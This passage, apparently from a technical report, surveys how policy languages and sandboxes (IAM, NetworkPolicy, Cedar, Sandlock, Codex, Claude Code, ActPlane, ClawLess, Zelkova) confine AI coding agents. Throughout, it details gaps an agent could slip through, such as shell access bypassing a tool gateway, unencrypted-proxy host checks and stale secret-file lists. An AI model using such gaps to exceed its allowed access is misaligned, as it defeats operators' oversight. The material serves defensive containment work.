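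For the test rule, the operator can write one policy that selects the agent's pod and allows no outgoing connections, and another that lets pods labelled "before-tests" connect to the documentation host. The launcher removes the label when the tests begin. The agent must not have permission to change labels. Whether connections that are already open get cut off depends on the cluster's network software.

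#### Policies without enforcement

Kubernetes stores NetworkPolicies but leaves their enforcement to a network plugin, which the cluster's operator chooses. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a policy has no effect if no installed component implements it. The cluster still accepts the policy and lists it among its resources.

minikube, a tool that runs a small cluster on a developer's own computer, documents such a case: its default installation does not support network policies. Flannel, a network plugin, does not support them by itself either, according to SCS's *KaaS Networking Standard*, a document from the Sovereign Cloud Stack project, although operators can combine it with another plugin, Calico, that does. An agent in such a cluster has the same network access as before, however well the operator wrote the policy.

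A correct network policy has no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce it. The operator has to check that the plugin enforces policies, or try a forbidden connection from inside the pod. The result may not carry over to another cluster, because the same policy file can confine the agent in production and do nothing on a developer's laptop.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Developers define their own types of principal, action and resource, so Cedar is not limited to AWS resources. Their application gets a decision from Cedar's authorizer before it acts. As in IAM, the authorizer denies by default, and a forbid policy overrides every permit.

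For agents, the application can be a gateway between the model and its tools. AWS offers one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In March 2026, AWS announced that customers could attach Cedar policies to the gateway (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The gateway checks each tool call and blocks it unless a policy permits it. It also omits tools that the agent could never use from the list it gives the model.

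Suppose the example agent fetches web pages and reads files through tools behind such a gateway. The documentation rule and the exception in the secrets rule then look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Fetch",
        resource == Host::"docs.example.com")
when { context.method == "GET" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ReadFile", resource)
when { resource.path like "*.env" };
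```

Both are exact for calls to these tools. Cedar can refer to the host and the method because the gateway receives the tool's arguments before they are encrypted. But AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent also has a shell on a machine with open network access, it can contact any host from that shell without Cedar evaluating the request.

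#### What Cedar leaves out

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the language's design as a balance between expressiveness and three other aims: fast decisions, protection against authoring mistakes, and policies that software can analyze exactly. Cedar gives up some expressiveness to achieve those aims. It has no general loops, and its policies cannot change data. Text matching allows a wildcard but not regular expressions. Arithmetic is limited to comparison, addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant. A policy can check whether a set contains a specific value, but it cannot search the set for values that meet a condition the policy defines.

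The last limit affects the secrets rule. Suppose an upload tool accepts a list of files. A Cedar policy can forbid the call if the list contains config/.env, but it cannot check whether any name in the list ends in .env. The developer can make the tool accept one file at a time, or have the gateway scan the list and pass the result to Cedar as a true-or-false value. The scan puts part of the rule in ordinary program code, which an analysis of the Cedar policy does not cover.

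Cedar also cannot keep a count of past requests. To enforce a limit such as "at most 20 requests per run", the application has to count the requests and pass the number to Cedar.

In return, decisions are quick and predictable. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that evaluation time normally grows in proportion to policy size, and at worst with its square. In tests by Cutler and colleagues on three sample applications, Cedar's median decision was 43 to 81 times as fast as that of Rego, a more expressive policy language. Because Cedar is a small language, a solver can also determine whether two sets of policies allow the same requests, which lets users check that an edit left access unchanged. No algorithm can do this in every case for the family of languages Rego belongs to, so Rego users can't get the same assurance, though they can write their own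 rules for combining policies and searching data.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the rules that Cedar cannot express end up. Cedar can probably express everything the operator needs to limit a tool's arguments. If most of the specification concerns history or the contents of long lists, the Cedar policy may be easy to verify but leave the important decisions to the code around it.

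#### Errors that open access

The test rule can also fail in Cedar when a value is missing. The gateway might pass Cedar a value showing whether tests have begun, and an operator might write a policy that forbids network tools "when context.testsBegun == true". If the gateway omits that value, Cedar cannot evaluate the policy and leaves it out of the decision, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) confirms. The agent may then be able to use network tools after tests have begun, which the operator meant to block. Skipping a faulty permit policy does not carry this risk because it can only reduce access.

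One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about authoring mistakes, illustrates this with a policy meant to keep users outside an administrators' network away from an administrative endpoint. The forbid rule tests a value that the application supplies only for requests from that network. Without that value, the forbid rule fails and the general permit applies, so the users it was meant to exclude can reach the endpoint.

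A more careful version of the test rule checks that the value exists:

```
forbid (principal, action in Action::"UsesNetwork", resource)
unless { context has testsBegun && context.testsBegun == false };
```

This version blocks the network tools unless the gateway explicitly reports that tests have not begun, so it fails closed. It relies on the operator to put every tool that uses the network into the group UsesNetwork. The value showing whether tests have begun must also come from a component the agent cannot influence. AWS similarly distinguishes a customer's status, which comes from a signed login token, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes.

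Cedar's validator can catch the faulty version before anyone deploys it. The validator uses a schema, which describes the values each request may contain, and rejects a policy that uses an optional value without first checking that it is present. Cedar itself does not require validation. One Cloud Please also suggests that the application treat any "allow" that comes with an evaluation error as a denial.

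### The example rules in the three languages

The table lists what each language can state and what is lost compared with the specification.

| Rule | IAM | NetworkPolicy | Cedar at a tool gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets rule | Exact for a copy in S3. Files on the agent's machine are not covered. | Not statable: no rules about files | Exact for a tool that reads one file at a time. Shell commands are not covered. |
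| Documentation rule | Not statable: a public website is not an AWS resource | Address and port only. GET and the host's name are lost. | Exact for a fetch tool. Shell commands are not covered. |
| Test rule | A fixed cutoff time, for AWS requests only | Stated with help: launcher changes the pod's label | Stated with help: gateway reports whether tests have begun |

IAM cannot detect that tests have begun, but it can refuse requests after a fixed time, such as 14:00. This substitute can allow too much access or too little. If the tests start at 13:50, the agent keeps access ten minutes too long, and if they start at 14:20, it loses access twenty minutes too early.

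An operator can combine the languages to close some of these gaps. If a NetworkPolicy lets the agent's pod connect only to the gateway, a shell command cannot reach the documentation host directly, and every web request has to pass the Cedar policy. Protecting secret files on the agent's own disk still requires one of the operating-system mechanisms.

### Three grants that were too wide

In three well-documented incidents, at Capital One, Microsoft and AWS itself, a policy allowed more than its owner intended. The available language could have expressed a narrower rule in each case, so these were overly broad grants rather than expressiveness gaps. Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, but they do show that a more expressive language alone would not have prevented these incidents.

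#### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, an American bank, announced on 29 July 2019 that an outsider had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers. The outsider accessed the data in March, and the bank confirmed the access on 19 July.

The federal criminal complaint attributed the breach to a misconfigured firewall. The outsider used an AWS role associated with the firewall, and that role had permission to list and read the bank's storage buckets. According to the complaint, the role did not normally list buckets. IAM enforced the policy as written, but the policy could have limited the role to named actions and buckets, which would have reduced the damage even with the firewall misconfigured. An agent with a broad role poses the same risk, because IAM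 evaluates the role's permissions and not the reason for the request.

#### Microsoft's storage token, 2023

Microsoft's AI researchers published training data on the code-sharing site GitHub with a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives whoever holds it access to stored files. Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the exposure, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token also exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Microsoft said no customer data was involved (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally leak 38TB of company data*).

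Such tokens can be limited to specific files, but this one covered the whole storage account, according to Wiz, as reported in TechTarget. It was also valid for too long. According to BornCity's *Data leak*, the researchers first posted the token on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021, and a renewal then extended it to October 2051. Wiz found it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated it within two days, according to Crouse (2023), in *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data*.

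The grant was also hard to find. BornCity explains that this is because users create these tokens on their own computers, and Azure keeps no record of them as objects. An administrator inspecting the storage account could see it as private while a link on a public website gave access to all of it.

#### AWS CodeBuild, 2026

AWS CodeBuild builds and tests software automatically. For a public repository, a filter can restrict which GitHub users may start a build. On 15 January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* disclosed that the filters on four of AWS's own open-source repositories were insufficient. One of those repositories held the JavaScript toolkit that, according to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, powers the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts.

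The filters matched user IDs against a regular expression that lacked the characters ^ and $, which tie a pattern to the beginning and end of the text. As ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos* explains, such a filter accepts any text that contains the pattern. If the approved ID were 12345, the filter would also accept 9123456. The pattern ^12345$ would accept only that ID.

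Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025, and AWS corrected the filters two days later, according to InfoQ (2026). Wiz argued that an attacker could have put every AWS account at risk through the toolkit, but AWS's audit found that only the researchers had used the flaw, and no customer environment was affected.

In a denial, the same omission blocks too much. Without its final $, the Seatbelt rule that blocks names ending in .env would also block an ordinary file called .env.example. The agent would fail to read a file it needs, and someone would probably notice. A grant that is too wide causes no such failure. The trusted users could start their builds, and Microsoft's collaborators could download their training data, so a test that tried only permitted actions would have passed in both cases.

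## How sandboxes translate rules the platform cannot state

When the platform cannot express a whole policy, a sandbox for agents usually divides the policy among several enforcement points. It gives the kernel the rules the kernel can express and passes the rest to a component with more information. It must then handle any rule that neither can check. Sandlock, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude Code all work this way, although they handle the leftover rules differently. Two research systems, ActPlane and ClawLess, instead add a richer policy language and compile it into checks on a program's requests to the kernel.

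### Dividing the rules in Sandlock

Wang and Zheng assign each rule to the earliest enforcement point that can decide it soundly. In Sandlock, Landlock enforces the static rules about paths, TCP ports and communication between processes, and a seccomp-bpf filter blocks system calls that Landlock does not cover. A supervisor enforces the runtime rules. It is an ordinary process that runs outside the sandbox and needs no administrator rights.

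Applied to the example specification, the division looks like this:

| Rule | Type | Enforcement point | What can still differ from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace rule | Static | Landlock | Permission changes elsewhere, unless the filter blocks them |
| Secrets rule | Static, for files that exist at launch | Landlock, with a list of permitted files | Files that appear during the run |
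| Documentation rule | Runtime | Supervisor and web proxy | GET, unless the agent's programs trust the proxy |
| Test rule | Runtime | Supervisor | Test programs that the supervisor does not recognize |

Wang and Zheng also count denied paths among the static rules. They do not explain how Sandlock excludes a path inside a readable directory, which Landlock cannot do by itself.

#### How the supervisor decides

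The supervisor uses a kernel feature called seccomp user notification. When the agent's program makes certain system calls, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor, which can refuse the call, let it continue or carry it out itself.

If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the program's memory again, which can reopen the timing gap that keeps seccomp-bpf from checking file names. Sandlock avoids this for network calls by never letting the original call continue. Its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection through a duplicate of the program's socket.

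When a program starts another program, the supervisor may need to read the command's arguments. It freezes every thread and process that could change them, then reads the arguments and lets the call proceed. If the system does not permit freezing, Sandlock blocks the new program from starting. The supervisor never checks file paths this way, because Landlock can check them without a timing gap.

The test rule uses this last kind of event. The application that runs the agent can register a function that the supervisor calls whenever a program starts. If the function recognizes the test program, it can remove network access for the rest of the run, without the agent restart that bubblewrap would require. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, because hostile code can use another name. An operator who needs a firm boundary can have the launcher start the tests itself, in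 a sandbox without network access.

#### Rules that neither layer can check

If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a timing gap or a mismatch in meaning, Sandlock denies the operation. For example, it blocks new programs when freezing is unavailable. This replaces the intended rule with a narrower one. A build that starts many programs would fail on such a machine, but it would not run programs with unchecked arguments.

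Sandlock's policy model excludes some rules. For example, an operator cannot allow "*.example.com" because the supervisor needs a definite list of addresses, and a wildcard does not provide one.

#### Measurements

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a six-core workstation and took the median of 20 runs. The command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock, and 44 times as long with Docker, a common container system. For an agent that runs 60 commands a minute, Sandlock would add 0.3 seconds per minute, and Docker about 16 seconds.

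The startup figure comes from Sandlock's default static rules. A policy that needs the web proxy may start more slowly, and the supervisor also delays network traffic that passes through it. In a test with 256-byte messages, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That hardly matters for an agent whose calls to a language model take at least a tenth of a second. Policies that restrict only TCP ports avoid this delay because Landlock enforces them in the kernel.

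Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allows and blocks what its policy states, and all ten passed. They covered file access, one permitted and one forbidden host, separation between stages of a task, and limits on processes and memory. None covered web-request rules or the function that reacts to new programs, so the evidence is weakest for the parts of Sandlock that handle the documentation rule and the test rule.

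### Hosts and web requests

The documentation rule names a host, but the kernel receives a numeric address. Sandlock looks up each permitted host when the sandbox starts and uses the resulting addresses for the whole run. This prevents someone who controls a permitted name from redirecting the agent to a different machine later. But if the documentation host moves to a new address during the run, the agent loses access to it.

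To check that a request uses GET, the supervisor redirects the connection to a proxy on the same machine, which reads the request's method, host and path. This works on an encrypted connection only if the agent's programs accept a certificate that the sandbox issues. Without the certificate, Sandlock enforces only the address, so the agent can send POST requests or contact another site at the same address.

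Codex and Claude Code check host names in a proxy on each connection, so an operator can use wildcards. They also confine the agent to that proxy, which Landlock's port rules cannot do. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex puts the command in a network namespace with no outside connection and adds a bridge that leads only to the proxy. A seccomp filter then stops the command from creating Unix sockets, which might offer another way out.

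Claude Code uses a similar arrangement on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, cannot connect even to permitted hosts. Blocking these programs is safer than letting them connect directly.

The proxy's decision is only as reliable as the host name it receives from the program. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list. The proxy also cannot distinguish GET from POST on an encrypted connection. An experimental setting lets it decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but adds no content filtering. Operators who need such filtering have to supply their own proxy. The domain rules in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation for Codex's permission profiles, also apply to hosts, not request methods. Of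 the three sandboxes, only Sandlock offers the whole documentation rule as a built-in option.

### Changing the task to fit the rules

An operator can sometimes enforce a rule by dividing the agent's work. For example, no monitor can check exactly, from a single run, that nothing the agent sends depends on the contents of a secret file. Sandlock can connect sandboxes in a pipeline, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another uses the network without access to the files. Each stage then needs only static rules.

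Data still passes between the stages through the pipe. Wang and Zheng point out that a compromised first stage can control what the second receives, so the operator must decide what data may pass. Sandlock enforces the separation but does not check that the operator has divided the task sensibly.

A sandbox can also delay the effects of an action. Sandlock can collect the agent's file changes in a separate layer, so that the operator can inspect them before applying or discarding them. This allows rules about the final result, such as "the agent may change at most five files", that would be awkward to enforce one write at a time. Sandlock cannot yet hold back network requests this way.

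### Codex's equivalence test

Codex has an additional translation problem because its code contains two models of filesystem policy. The newer model stores a list of paths, each marked "read", "write" or "deny", and a rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path. The older model cannot represent a denial. On Linux, Codex normally enforces the newer model with bubblewrap and keeps an older Landlock-based method as a fallback.

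Before using that fallback, Codex tests whether the older model can express the policy without loss. It converts the policy from the newer model to the older one and back, and uses Landlock only if the result gives the same access as the original after resolving paths relative to the current directory. OpenAI calls a policy that passes this test "sandbox-equivalent".

OpenAI gives an example policy that fails this test:

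```
/repo      = write
/repo/a    = none
/repo/a/b  = write
```

The older model can record that /repo is writable but not that /repo/a is off limits (a "deny" rule, formerly spelled "none"). Converting the policy to the older model and back therefore makes /repo/a writable. Because the result differs from the original policy, Codex uses bubblewrap, which can express the exception.

The test finds an expressiveness gap without a hand-written list of unsupported rules. But it compares two descriptions of a policy and does not test what the kernel enforces. A mistake in the code that turns either description into Landlock rules or mounts could still give the agent more access than the policy allows.

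#### The review that found missing denials

The equivalence test matters because Codex's developers had already encountered this kind of loss. In March 2026, bolinfest (2026), in *linux-sandbox*, proposed a change that passed the newer policy to the helper program that builds the Linux sandbox. An automated reviewer, also based on Codex, posted two warnings about the proposed code:

- The helper still built bubblewrap's view of the files from the older model. Linux would therefore silently ignore any denial in the newer policy.
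- If a command requested extra permissions, Codex rebuilt its policy from the older model. Permission to read one directory could therefore reopen another that the operator had denied.

The developers merged the change on 8 March and fixed both problems in separate changes within about a day. The first fix, described in OpenAI's *linux-sandbox*, builds the mounts directly from the newer policy. It applies denials after all readable and writable mounts so that no later mount can uncover a denied path, and it adds tests for this. The second fix, included in the Codex fork *Agent IDE* (2026), keeps denied paths denied when Codex adds permissions.

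In the example above, applying every denial last would also have hidden /repo/a/b, which the operator wanted to be writable. On 12 March, OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026) introduced a version in which the helper preserves such nested exceptions by mounting broader paths before narrower ones. The same change made Codex reject configurations that the Landlock method cannot represent safely.

The commit notes in bolinfest's proposal also describe this loss in the macOS profile, which could allow more than the policy Codex had computed, and in the check that decides whether an edit needs the user's approval. In all these places, the kernel mechanism could enforce the denial, but Codex had discarded it in an earlier conversion. A sandbox can therefore have an expressiveness gap between two of its own internal formats, and an operator who studied only bubblewrap or Seatbelt would miss it.

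### File patterns that become lists

In a Codex permission profile, the operator can write the secrets rule almost exactly as it appears in the specification:

```
"."        = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

On macOS, Codex turns the second line into a Seatbelt rule with a regular expression, which needs no list of files. Bubblewrap doesn't support patterns, so on Linux Codex searches the repository for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and mounts an unreadable file over each one. The search includes hidden files and files that the project's version control ignores, which often contain secrets. If a match is a symbolic link, Codex also hides the file it points to.

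Codex normally searches with ripgrep, a file-search tool, and uses its own slower search if ripgrep is not installed. If ripgrep is installed but fails, Codex stops setting up the sandbox. This avoids relying on an incomplete list, which would leave some secrets exposed without any visible sign.

The list is a snapshot, so it misses .env files that appear during the run, although Codex searches again when it starts the next sandbox. If the operator instead protects an exact path that does not exist yet in a writable directory, Codex blocks the first missing part of the path so that the agent cannot create it.

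The snapshot also misses files below the search's maximum depth, if the operator sets one. Operators may do this because a full search of a large repository can slow every start. With a maximum of 2, Codex would hide config/.env but leave a .env file four directories down readable, even though the profile would still contain a rule that appears to deny every .env file. OpenAI suggests listing each depth explicitly instead (*.env, */*.env and so on), which makes the limit visible in the policy.

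Windows also needs a snapshot because its access lists don't support name patterns. Codex adds a denial to each matching file before the command starts. OpenAI notes that Codex covers both the path in the policy and the file's real location. Codex also removes old denials when the policy changes, because Windows stores them on disk.

### Ambiguous entries in Claude Code

A rule can also be ambiguous before the sandbox translates it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this problem with IPv6 network addresses, which use colons to separate their parts. A colon also introduces a port number, so the entry ::1:443 could mean the address ::1 at port 443 or an address that ends in 443.

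Claude Code resolves the doubt differently depending on the list:

- In a deny list, it blocks every reading that it can parse.
- In an allow list, it uses the reading with a port if that parses cleanly. It may also drop the entry, because it never allows more than the operator wrote.

Both choices avoid excess access, but they can block too much. If the operator meant only one reading of a deny-list entry, the agent also loses access to whatever the other reading covers. Dropping an entry from an allow list blocks a host that the operator wanted to permit. The operator can at least see from a failed connection that something is wrong.

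The documentation gives one exception, which is that a deny entry Claude Code cannot parse in any way blocks nothing. A typing mistake can therefore disable a denial while the agent continues to work normally. The diagnostic command claude doctor lists entries with unreliable spellings. Putting the address in square brackets, as in [::1]:443, removes the ambiguity.

#### Credentials that the agent can use but not read

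Keeping credentials outside the sandbox also blocks their legitimate uses, such as logging in to a package registry. Claude Code can restore some of these uses by masking a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to hosts the operator has approved. The operator can thus let the agent use a key at a given host without letting it read the key, a rule that a file permission cannot express.

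The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real key. If the operator has not enabled decryption, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the key remains protected.

Claude Code can mask only individual text files of up to 8 MiB. If the operator asks it to mask a directory, a file pattern, a larger file or a file in an unsupported encoding, it blocks access instead. On macOS, it blocks access to every file the operator asks it to mask. Tools that need a blocked file then fail, but the secret stays hidden.

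Partial masks have a less cautious default. When a file contains a secret among ordinary settings, an operator can supply a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the mask and leaves the whole file readable on Linux. Anthropic explains that this suits credentials that may legitimately be absent. But the pattern may also fail because a tool has changed its file format or the operator made a mistake, and then the agent can read a secret that the settings list as masked. Anthropic recommends changing `onExtractNoMatch` from "warn" to "deny" when the secret might be present but the pattern might miss it.

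### ActPlane

Sandlock's supervisor can react to one event at a time, but the application around it has to store the history of earlier events. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps this history in the kernel.

They first studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In 64 popular code repositories, they found 1,361 instructions that require, forbid or restrict an action. Of these, 17% concerned only reasoning or style, and 38% could be checked only by inspecting file contents. Another 29% could be checked from a single event, such as one command, and 16% depended on several events. "Run the full test suite before committing" belongs to the last group, and a program cannot enforce it without knowing which command runs the tests. About 74% of the instructions that concern observable actions lacked some detail of this kind.

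ActPlane therefore lets an agent write the precise rules after reading the project. A compiler turns them into tables for eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel. One such rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. Rules can also track data with labels. For example, a process that reads a .env file acquires a label, which passes to files it writes and programs it starts, and a rule can block any labelled process from connecting to the network.

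An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, so the operator's rules load before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but cannot remove any. Zheng and colleagues offer security guarantees only for the operator's rules. Rules that the agent adds later help a cooperative agent comply.

#### Results

In the main test, a language model translated 38 rules for ActPlane and four alternatives. Zheng and colleagues then tested each system on 190 recorded runs, 114 of which broke a rule. They counted a violation as resolved only if the agent complied again afterwards. ActPlane handled 75.8% of the runs correctly, while the alternatives handled between 45.3% and 53.7%.

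For containment, the more relevant figure is the share of violations that triggered a rule, which was 77.2% for ActPlane. ActPlane's advantage was largest when the forbidden action happened inside a script or another program, where systems that inspect only the agent's tool calls detected almost nothing. After the model revised the rules once in response to the misses, detection rose to 94.7%, but that figure comes from the same runs that prompted the revisions.

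Much of the gain in compliance came from error messages. A version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explanation detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections. With an explanation such as "run the tests first", the agent complied after 97.7% of detections. ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, 17 of them because a translated rule was too broad.

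In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that invite harmful actions, a model wrote the rules from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a service that ActPlane's kernel hooks do not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

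ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replay of agent commands under 32 rules, and at most 8.4% to a Linux kernel build under 100 rules. But it needs a privileged process to load its kernel programs, whereas Sandlock needs no special privileges.

Rules also differ in their effect. "Block" prevents an action, "kill" ends the process after the action has happened, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. When a model translated all 607 instructions that ActPlane could in principle enforce, 66% of the resulting clauses were notifications. All 607 translations compiled, which shows only that the kernel can run them. Two other models checked whether the translations kept the instructions' meaning, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

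### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a formal model and assumes that the agent will eventually turn malicious. The model covers files, processes, network sockets and devices, and defines what each of three parties may do with them: the agent, the scripts it downloads, and the monitor that supervises both. One permission, "Visible", lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it, much like a mask in Claude Code.

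Rules can depend on earlier actions. In simplified form, one rule is

Read(secret file) ⇒ □ ¬Write(network socket),

where □ means "at all later times". Once the agent has read the secret, it may not send anything. Schneider's two-state machine could enforce this rule. It is a narrower substitute for "do not send the secret", because it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. ActPlane's labels can be less restrictive, since a process that never received the secret can keep its connection.

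ClawLess checks a configuration with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and similar values can be made true. Among other requirements, downloaded scripts must never have more permissions than the agent, and the agent must never have more than the monitor. If a developer gives the agent permission to run a downloaded script directly, the solver reports a conflict with the rule that such scripts must run in their own sandbox.

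A compiler then translates the permissions into rules for system calls. The translation requires care because one permission may correspond to many calls, and one call may need several permissions. For example, sendfile copies data from a file to a socket, so it needs permission to read the file and write to the socket. ClawLess applies the rules with eBPF programs and runs the agent on gVisor, a layer that handles most of the agent's system calls before they reach the host's kernel.

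Lu and colleagues report no measurements of speed, blocked attacks or completed tasks for ClawLess, so the design's practical value is still unknown. Its eBPF programs attach to tracepoints, places where the kernel reports events, but they do not explain how a failed check stops the call. ActPlane uses tracepoints only to observe actions or to end a process afterwards, and uses a different type of hook to block an action in advance.

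The security argument also assumes that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is never true in practice. The solver checks the configuration against the formal rules, but it does not check the table that links permissions to system calls. If that table omitted a call that can write to a socket, the agent could use that call to send data even though the policy had passed the solver's check.

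## Proving that a cloud policy is no wider than intended

An SMT solver can check an IAM or Cedar policy against every possible request at once, because these policies are precise enough for a program to turn them into logical formulas. Tests cannot cover every request that a wildcard policy applies to, because the number is unlimited. Testing only permitted actions cannot reveal excess access, and testing forbidden actions covers only the ones somebody thought of.

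### The central check

Let P be the policy to check and Q a limit, written as another policy that allows the most the agent should ever have. P(r) means that P allows the request r. P is no wider than Q if Q allows every request that P allows. The tool asks the solver whether any request makes this formula true:

P(r) ∧ ¬Q(r)

The solver searches for a request that P allows and Q forbids. If there is none, it has proved that P is no wider than Q, even for files that nobody has created yet. When Q states the containment specification exactly, the set of all such requests is the excess access, E \ I.

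Exchanging P and Q gives the lost access. The two questions together have four possible outcomes:

| Does P allow something Q forbids? | Does Q allow something P forbids? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | P and Q are equivalent |
| Yes | No | P is more permissive |
| No | Yes | P is less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | P and Q are incomparable |

#### A wildcard that reaches too far

Suppose the example repository is in an S3 bucket called example-repo, and the operator keeps copies in another bucket called example-repo-backup. The agent's policy P is:

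```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-repo*" },
{ "Effect": "Deny",  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-repo/*.env" }
```

The author meant the first asterisk to cover everything inside example-repo. The limit Q has the same Deny but expresses that intent correctly by putting a slash before the asterisk (example-repo/*).

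Both policies concern only s3:GetObject, so only the resource name matters. Leaving out the shared beginning "arn:aws:s3:::", define three statements about the name:

- A: it begins with "example-repo".
- B: it begins with "example-repo/".
- S: it ends with ".env".

The policies then become

P = A ∧ ¬(B ∧ S)

Q = B ∧ ¬(B ∧ S) = B ∧ ¬S

and the formula for the solver is

P ∧ ¬Q = A ∧ ¬(B ∧ S) ∧ (¬B ∨ S).

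If B were true, the last bracket would require S, but the middle one rules out B and S together, so B must be false. This leaves A ∧ ¬B. Any name that begins with "example-repo" and does not continue with a slash is a solution, such as example-repo-backup/config/.env. The agent can therefore read the backup copy of a secret file, and the Deny does not block this because it covers only the original bucket.

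A test that tried to read all 200 files in the repository would have passed, since 197 reads would succeed and 3 would fail, as intended. Adding the missing slash to P changes the formula to B ∧ ¬S ∧ (¬B ∨ S), which cannot be true.

The bare name example-repo also satisfies A ∧ ¬B, although it names a bucket, not a file that anyone could read. An analysis is sound if it never misses a violation and complete if it never reports a false one. Soundness matters more for containment because a missed violation leaves the access open, while a false alarm only wastes some time.

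### Zelkova

AWS built Zelkova, the first large tool of this kind for IAM. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how Zelkova encodes each policy as a formula over the principal, the action and the resource. Every condition key adds two variables, one for whether the request carries the key and one for its value.

The extra variable lets the solver detect when a missing key makes a policy wider than intended. StringEquals becomes "the key exists and has this value", while StringEqualsIfExists becomes "if the key exists, it has this value", which is true when the key is absent. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that both appear to accept messages only from a single source. The first uses ArnEquals. The second uses ForAllValues:ArnEquals, so anyone can send a message that carries no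 source key. Zelkova correctly reports only the second policy as open to the world.

For names with up to two asterisks, Zelkova uses simple tests such as "begins with" and "ends with". It converts more complicated patterns to regular expressions. It treats an internet address as 32 bits and compares only the bits that a range fixes, so it can prove that 11.22.33.0/24 lies inside 11.22.0.0/16.

#### Writing a limit as a policy

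Users write limits for Zelkova in the IAM language itself. In one example, a university wants every file read to come from its own network. The limit needs two statements:

- Allow file reads from the university's network.
- Allow every other action from anywhere.

Without the second statement, a policy that allowed uploads would violate the limit, even though the university's rule is not about uploads. An operator could use the same pattern to require that an agent's credentials work only from the sandbox's network.

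#### Complexity and speed

Backes and colleagues state that wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

Most real policies are much easier to check than the worst case. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It ran three solvers in parallel and used the first answer. Two were the general solvers Z3 and CVC4, which both failed to determine whether any text matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern only adds a requirement to the second. AWS therefore built a third solver for such patterns. It was the fastest on only 525 of one million questions that had a solution, but the other two often never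 finished on those 525.

Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot encode. An operator who wants to fail closed has to treat that result as a failed check. The 2018 version did not show users the offending request, so when they learned that a policy was too wide, they still had to work out why.

In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that the figure is now a billion a day and that Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete.

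### Several policies together

Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, but IAM usually applies several to a request. Barnett and colleagues show that combining the separate results with "and" and "or" can give a wrong answer. In their cross-account example, the bucket's policy names only an account, and the role Ace gets its access through that account. A tool that required both the bucket's policy and Ace's own policy to allow Ace would miss this access, which is the dangerous kind of error for a containment check.

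Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, solves this by asking about the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. Leaving aside explicit denials, the condition for access is:

Ace's policy allows Ace ∧ (the bucket's policy allows Ace ∨ the bucket's policy allows Ace's account)

Each part is a Zelkova formula, and the solver receives the combined formula as one question.

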